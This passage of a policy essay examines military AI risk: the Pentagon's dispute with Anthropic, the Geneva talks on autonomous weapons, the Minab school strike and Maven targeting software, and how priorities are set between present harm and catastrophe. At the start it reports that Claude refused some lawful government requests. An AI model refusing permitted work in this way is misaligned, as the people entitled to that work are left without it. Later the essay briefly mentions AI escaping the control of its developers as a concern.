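The court record also contains better evidence for the Pentagon's position than the missile hypothetical, because it includes actual refusals. PJ Media reports that Claude had refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages about violence. A model that refuses lawful work in routine use might also refuse it in a crisis. But testing can find a fault that common, and Anthropic had built a separate version, Claude Gov, to handle more of this work.

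The ruling does not show whether keeping Claude was more dangerous than removing it, because the majority only had to decide whether the department's fear was reasonable and covered by the law. At the end of September, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defense work. The appeals ruling did not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. Lin's decision was still in effect, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

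Albergotti also cites an argument in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that Congress should set rules on military AI rather than leave them to bargaining between a defense secretary and a chief executive. A law would apply to every supplier, and no company could drop it to win a contract. It would not bind other countries. The talks in Geneva were meant to do that.

### The case for a treaty

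Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. Its protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the convention's group of government experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This definition doesn't mention AI, and some autonomous weapons don't use it.

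Most of the case for a treaty rests on problems that a wrongful attack on a single family would raise, not on rare catastrophes. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such complex judgments and is concerned about who would be accountable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds that a weapon is hard to use lawfully if its user does not know what, when or where it will strike.

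The argument from dignity against autonomous weapons that target people would apply even if those weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Cordula Droege, a director at the ICRC, told the Guardian, according to Qubit, that letting machines target human beings is a moral line nobody should cross. She does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

Other arguments concern mass harm. The UN human rights office warns that weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminal organizations. Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the ICRC also pointed to AI's growing ability to operate outside the control of its developers, testers or users. A third concern is fast escalation between automated forces.

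| Argument for a treaty | Depends on rare events? | Would better machines answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons may break the laws of war | No | Partly |
| Nobody may be accountable for a machine's mistake | No | No |
| Machines should not decide to kill people | No | No |
| Armed groups could carry out mass attacks | Yes | No, they could make it worse |
| Automated forces could escalate a conflict | Yes | Partly |

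These arguments do not all support the same rules. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The arguments about law and human dignity support this position well. But neither ban would cover a predictable weapon that attacks only objects, even though it could destroy an early-warning radar or a missile submarine. The restrictions on weapons that attack objects might therefore do more to reduce the risk of nuclear escalation than the ban on those that target people.

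### Who wanted what

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In August, the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, including 66 members of the convention. The expert group then adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript, but left open whether the rules should be binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

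Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the convention's review conference in November start negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. EU diplomats quoted by Politico said that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted them, according to Stanciuc's summary of the Politico report. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

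The opponents can point out that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and that states can conduct their own reviews, as the United States does under Directive 3000.09. A government can adopt national rules without waiting for its rivals and can update them as the technology changes. But under such rules, each government judges its own weapons and can relax its rules when it feels threatened, which is when a mistake would be most dangerous.

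Fear of falling behind is also harder to dismiss for autonomous weapons than for nuclear launch. A state that kept to a ban while its rival cheated could lose battles, and cheating would be hard to detect because a software update might turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. A treaty's supporters therefore have to explain how it would work without full inspection. Part of the answer may be that many of the weapons they want to ban, such as unpredictable ones, also work poorly as weapons.

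### What happened in Geneva in November

The convention decides by consensus, so a single member can block an agreement. On Monday 16 November, the first day of the conference, Russia objected to the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the talks had to continue informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text weakened over the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account is critical. By his account, supporters first gave up their demand for a binding protocol and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still included a call for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions.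 Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

In the final decision, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on these weapons under the laws of war, and the expert group will report in 2028. The group may recommend a binding protocol, but any member can block one. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

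The experts' new task goes slightly further than their previous one, which was to "consider and formulate" only "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). They now have to write the instrument itself. But formal negotiations will not have started by Guterres's deadline, and Russia and the United States have kept their veto.

AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports activists' claims that armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. If the activists are right, two more years of talks could matter a good deal, because armed forces are more willing to give up a weapon before they depend on it.

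Løvold concludes that states that want strong rules will have to make them elsewhere. Supporters of the bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions did this when consensus talks failed, and got treaties that the United States, Russia and China have not joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could address much of the concern about law and dignity, because each state that joined would stop using the banned weapons, and others might come under pressure to do the same. It would do much less to prevent escalation between the major powers, because that danger comes mainly from the states most likely to stay outside the treaty.

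## Does attention to rare catastrophes distort priorities?

The promises about nuclear launch and the talks on autonomous weapons both exclude most of the AI that armed forces use to choose targets, because that software only advises the people who order the strikes. Some critics blame such gaps on the attention that nuclear war and human extinction receive. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes this line to dispute it.

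### Harm that is already happening

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Other counts are somewhat higher. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The school had once been inside the compound but was walled off some time between 2013 and 2016.

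About nine months later, the Pentagon had still not published its investigation, according to *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran*, the Iranian news agency ABNA's summary of a Newsweek article. Public knowledge of the causes therefore comes mostly from officials who talked to reporters. By their account, American databases still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

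AI's role is less clear. American planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to propose targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March, former military officials blamed people and old data for the school strike, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target.

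Officials familiar with the investigation later told Bloomberg that some US Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarizes their account and includes Palantir's reply that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

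These accounts are compatible. The wrong information was in the database before Maven used it, and no published evidence shows that a program chose the school by itself. But if the planners expected the software to catch old data and Palantir did not consider that its job, they were relying on a check that did not exist, which is an everyday form of automation bias. The same officials said that the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to check targets, and that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff. The strike might therefore have happened without AI.

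The evidence about Gaza is more disputed. Israel's military has said it uses a system called Gospel to propose targets. In April 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine anonymously that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said a check had found Lavender wrong about 10 percent of the time, and they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. If those figures are right, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders cannot verify either account without the software and the strike records.

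In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) treat the allegations about Gaza as established. They argue that policymakers neglected AI's use in targeting and surveillance by focusing on the possibility that it would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their main example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which made developers report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data.

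Almost no model at the time reached these thresholds, and a program that ranks people as targets can be much smaller. Such a program needs personal data, which the thresholds do not cover. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want to limit the personal data in commercial models, and think armed forces may have to keep their systems entirely separate from such models.

The gap they describe is real, but it is harder to show that fear of catastrophic weapons caused it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harm into three steps: the supposed effect has to exist, the talk has to have caused it, and the effect has to take attention away from present harm. Critics say, for example, that warnings about extinction attract investment in AI. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment,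 which then led to the warnings.

The lack of rules on targeting software also has a simpler explanation, which is that armed forces want the software, keep it secret and prefer to regulate it themselves, as they do with autonomous weapons. If President Biden's executive order on AI had been drawing attention away from better rules, revoking it should have helped. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the Pentagon then reduced its protection of civilians. This is weak evidence that the order wasn't the obstacle, because an administration that dislikes regulation would probably have opposed both kinds of rules.

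#### A test of the distraction argument

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of the argument that attention to catastrophe distorts priorities. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, two in the United States and one in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. All the headlines were based on real ones, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the same newspaper style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much impact they would have.

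The headlines about threats to humanity raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

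The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But they measured the effect of reading five headlines once, and they concerned AI in general rather than military AI. People can also rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a ministry with ten analysts cannot assign all ten to nuclear warning and all ten to targeting. Small countries may send the same diplomat to every meeting on military AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

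A better test would compare budgets, staff and meeting time before and after governments began to worry about extinction. The UN General Assembly passed resolutions on both AI in nuclear command and military AI in general in the same session in 2025, so attention to nuclear risk did not keep the broader subject off the agenda. Talk of extinction may also have too little political influence to displace many other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that it has not led to lasting public mobilization, and that concern about AI rises when campaigns mention nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

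### The easily imagined danger and the likely one

People who worry about catastrophes may also focus on the wrong ones. Governments have promised the most on preventing a computer from launching nuclear missiles by itself, although a false warning, bad advice or an escalating conventional war is more likely to lead to disaster.

Researchers have had similar blind spots. Maas and colleagues found that studies of AI and global catastrophe mostly dealt with future systems developed outside the armed forces. Those that did consider military AI had concentrated on "killer robots" and nuclear weapons. Armed forces were putting much of their work on AI into logistics, maintenance and training, which rarely seem dangerous enough to study.

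Some nuclear officials doubted that AI deserved any of their time. Pranay Vaddi recalled in his ChinaTalk interview that people in the field said they had "a lot of other problems". They were trying to decide how many weapons the United States needed, and its modernization programs were late and over budget. They also worried that China might seize territory and that Russia might try to coerce a NATO member.

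These priorities were reasonable. If the most likely nuclear war begins with an invasion of Taiwan or an attack on a NATO country, a month spent on preventing that invasion or attack may do more good than a month spent on military AI. But AI would affect the same crises, for instance by tracking China's mobile missiles or advising a president about Russia's intentions. An official who sets AI aside as a separate, less urgent subject could miss its influence on those crises.

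Starting with a danger that everyone can picture can also be useful. The American promise in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions took almost no effort and gave diplomats wording to propose to China. So far there is little sign that such promises lead to harder ones, since no nuclear-armed state voted for the UN resolution that extended human control to the whole command system.

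The likely failure looks more like Minab than like the film *WarGames*. A database contained an old record, the staff were in a hurry, and some of them expected the software to notice what they had missed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, Central Command's commander has said that humans make the final decisions on strikes, so the process had a human in the loop. In a war against a nuclear-armed state, a similar error could lead planners to attack a base that they thought was purely conventional but that also housed nuclear missiles.

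### Fear and probability

Focusing on worst cases may make people less able to judge how likely those cases are. Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect" in a 2002 article of that name. He argued that when a danger arouses strong feelings, people react to the outcome and hardly notice its probability.

Sunstein relied partly on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. They typically offered $1 when the chance was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. To avoid the same chances of a painful electric shock, they typically offered $7 and $10. A shock that was 99 times as likely raised the amount by less than half. Sunstein also asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk was ten times as high, they offered more, but far less than ten times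 as much.

If officials and voters neglect probability when they think about nuclear war, as students did when answering hypothetical questions about electric shocks, they may treat a yearly risk of one in a million much like a risk of one in a hundred. Probability neglect can also cause them to do too little. A new warning procedure that reduced the risk of a mistaken launch by 90 percent would still leave some risk, so it might do little to reassure frightened people, and its sponsors might get little credit. Defense officials have staff and statistics that the students lacked, so they may be less prone to this error. But Dick Cheney's rule of treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty made probability neglect a policy, and governments that imagine a rival with a decisive advantage can make the same mistake.

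The political scientist John Mueller argues in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that fear has distorted nuclear policy since 1945. Much of his evidence is alarming predictions that turned out to be wrong. In 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said that some nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years if the arms race continued. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and there are still only nine.

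Mueller also estimates the chance that terrorists could obtain and explode a nuclear bomb. He lists 20 obstacles, from finding the material to setting off the weapon. If terrorists had a 50 percent chance of overcoming each one, they would succeed about once in a million attempts. He adds that attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have killed many people, especially in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

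The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who claims that nuclear war is certain or imminent, but they are much weaker evidence against modest estimates of the risk. If the risk had been 1 percent a year since 1949, there would still have been a 46 percent chance of no nuclear war in those 77 years.

The calculation about terrorists is also sensitive to the chances it assumes. If their chance of overcoming each obstacle were 80 percent, they would succeed in about 1 attempt out of 87, about 12,000 times as often as in the original calculation. Mueller has no better way to measure these chances than the people he criticizes. His argument about terrorists has little bearing on false alarms in states that already have thousands of warheads and the means to launch them.

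Mueller is still right that the horror of an outcome is not evidence of how likely it is, as the case of Pascal's mugger also showed. He is also right to count the harm precautions do. Threat inflation is most likely when the people who assess a danger gain from exaggerating it, as happened with the missile gap. Catastrophic-risk researchers depend on grants to study catastrophes, so their estimates deserve some of the same suspicion.

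### Resilience or control

Fear of catastrophe can also influence who controls a technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, criticizes "nonproliferation," its term for keeping powerful AI in a few hands through export controls, licenses or bans on publishing models. This approach appeals to people who expect AI to become superintelligent, because a government can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands.

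Narayanan and Kapoor think that policies restricting capable AI models would make most risks worse. The methods for building these models are widely known and the costs keep falling, so a government would have to impose ever harsher restrictions. With fewer models available, more organizations would depend on each one, and attackers could exploit a single flaw against all of them. In the 2000s, worms spread in a similar way through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. If somebody leaked a restricted model, a society that had counted on keeping it secret would have few other defenses.

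They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit harm from any source. Hospitals and power companies could use AI to find weaknesses in their own networks before attackers do, and laboratories that make synthetic DNA could better screen their orders. Many of these measures would help whether or not AI becomes superintelligent.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that nuclear nonproliferation has required an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It could work at least partly because bombs need enriched uranium or similar material, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and according to the essay, other states can catch up with the best models within months. The essay also warns that governments would keep expanding their control over AI, and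 cites the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as one example.

Their essays are mostly about civilian uses, and the first explicitly excludes military AI, but some of the reasoning also applies to military uses. NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), so a fault in that software could mislead several allied forces at once. Secrecy would make it harder for one of them to warn the others. An armed force that used several independent programs, and kept people who could work without any of them, would be more resilient but would spend more on software and training.

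Resilience only helps when recovery is possible, though. After a computer worm, engineers can restore the files and close the security gap. Nobody could recover from human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, so prevention is the only defense against them. Nuclear war is an intermediate case, because food stocks could save many survivors but preparation could not bring back the people killed in the cities.

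The two approaches overlap more than the argument suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor count measures that make harm less likely after a shock as resilience, and a false alarm is such a shock. Leaders can get through one without firing if they can check it against a different kind of sensor and have weapons that would survive an attack. In this case, resilience prevents the irreversible event. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that nuclear war is a real risk. They call a risk "speculative" only if further evidence could show that it is zero, and they apply the term to catastrophic loss of control but not to nuclear war.

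Some conflicts remain. Those who favor publishing models openly but cautiously concede that it could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They would publish anyway and be ready to change course. That is sensible only if clear warning signs come early enough, because no government can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

Governments have also done much less for resilience than Narayanan and Kapoor would like, as both writers admit. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies and many private organizations to cooperate, while a president can restrict a few companies by decree. An imperfect restriction that a government would enforce may therefore do more good than a better program it would never fund.

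### What the next dollar achieves

A government deciding where to spend its next $10 million needs to know more than which danger is larger. In a hypothetical example, targeting errors kill 500 civilians a year, and a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people has a 0.5 percent chance of starting each year. The expected loss from nuclear war is 500,000 deaths a year, 1,000 times the loss from targeting errors.

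Suppose that $10 million a year spent on extra analysts would prevent a tenth of the deaths from mistaken strikes, saving 50 lives a year. To do as much good, the same amount spent on preventing nuclear war would have to lower its yearly probability by 1 in 2 million, from 0.5 percent to 0.49995 percent. The reduction might be much larger if the money paid engineers to remove a serious fault shared by two warning sensors, or zero if it paid for a conference about computers that launch missiles.

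Each additional $10 million also does less good than the one before, because the first analysts would check the most doubtful targets and later ones would find fewer mistakes. A government should therefore keep moving money to wherever it currently does the most good, which will usually mean spending some on both dangers.

The comparison is uneven because a government can count mistaken strikes, while nobody can observe a change of 1 in 2 million in the risk of nuclear war. Officials who funded only measurable results would neglect nuclear risk entirely, but if they accepted any claimed reduction, they would fund whoever described the worst disaster. A reasonable compromise is to require anyone who wants money for nuclear safety to name a specific fault, show how it could contribute to a launch and explain how the money would fix it.

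Adding up lives in this way also ignores who causes the deaths. Many people think a state has a stronger duty not to kill civilians with its own weapons than to reduce a risk it shares with others. On that view, the United States should have checked its targets in Minab properly even if the money for those checks could have saved more expected lives elsewhere.

Fortunately, some measures help with both problems:

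| Measure | Against mistaken strikes | Against nuclear war by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with planted errors | Show whether staff notice an outdated target | Show whether officers notice a false warning |
| More time to decide | Lets analysts compare old and new images | Lets leaders wait for a second sensor |
| Incident reporting | Helps other units avoid the same error | Reveals faults before a crisis |

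Tests have to cover the whole process. Military Times cites Defense Department data that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent. That is worrying, but a perfect score would not have saved the school, because the reported error was in the record of what the building was used for. Testers could have found that weakness by inserting an outdated record that listed a school as a base and checking whether any person or system flagged it.

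Comparing old and new satellite images for each of the first day's 1,000 targets, at one hour per target, would have taken 125 analysts only eight hours, and planners could have had it done before the war began. An article in Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and lacks only the commitment to use them. If so, a little more spending on this work could do a lot of good.

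Incident reporting is worse. The Straits Times reported in October that officials had described the Minab investigation as nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon still called it ongoing. A provision in the House defense bill would require the Pentagon to send the committee its final report within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline indefinitely by not declaring the report complete.

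Without official reports, outsiders must rely on the news. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident database, includes a machine-written summary that states as fact that Maven's recommendations contributed to the strike. The entry dates from March, months before Bloomberg reported the investigators' findings on the use of AI. Such an entry can alert researchers to a case, but engineers could not use it to fix anything.

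Governments can therefore justify much of this work without deciding whether present harm or rare catastrophe matters more. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the harm existing AI does can also add to existential risk. An officer who learns from daily use that nobody checks the software may stop checking it too, and may carry that habit to a post assessing missile warnings.

In other cases the two aims conflict. A published report on a mistaken strike helps allies and the public, but it may also show an enemy how to deceive the software. A government can partly resolve this by publishing the causes and the number of deaths but giving the technical details only to cleared inspectors.

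Surveillance poses a more difficult conflict. Frequent, detailed satellite images could show that a former barracks has become a school, helping an armed force spare civilians. The same images could help it track a rival's mobile missiles, which might make the rival fear for its deterrent and give itself less time to make decisions. The government could give up some of the new sensors, or try to reassure the rival by limiting the weapons that could use the images against its missiles. Either choice would have drawbacks, and the people made safer in a war might not be those made safer in a nuclear crisis.
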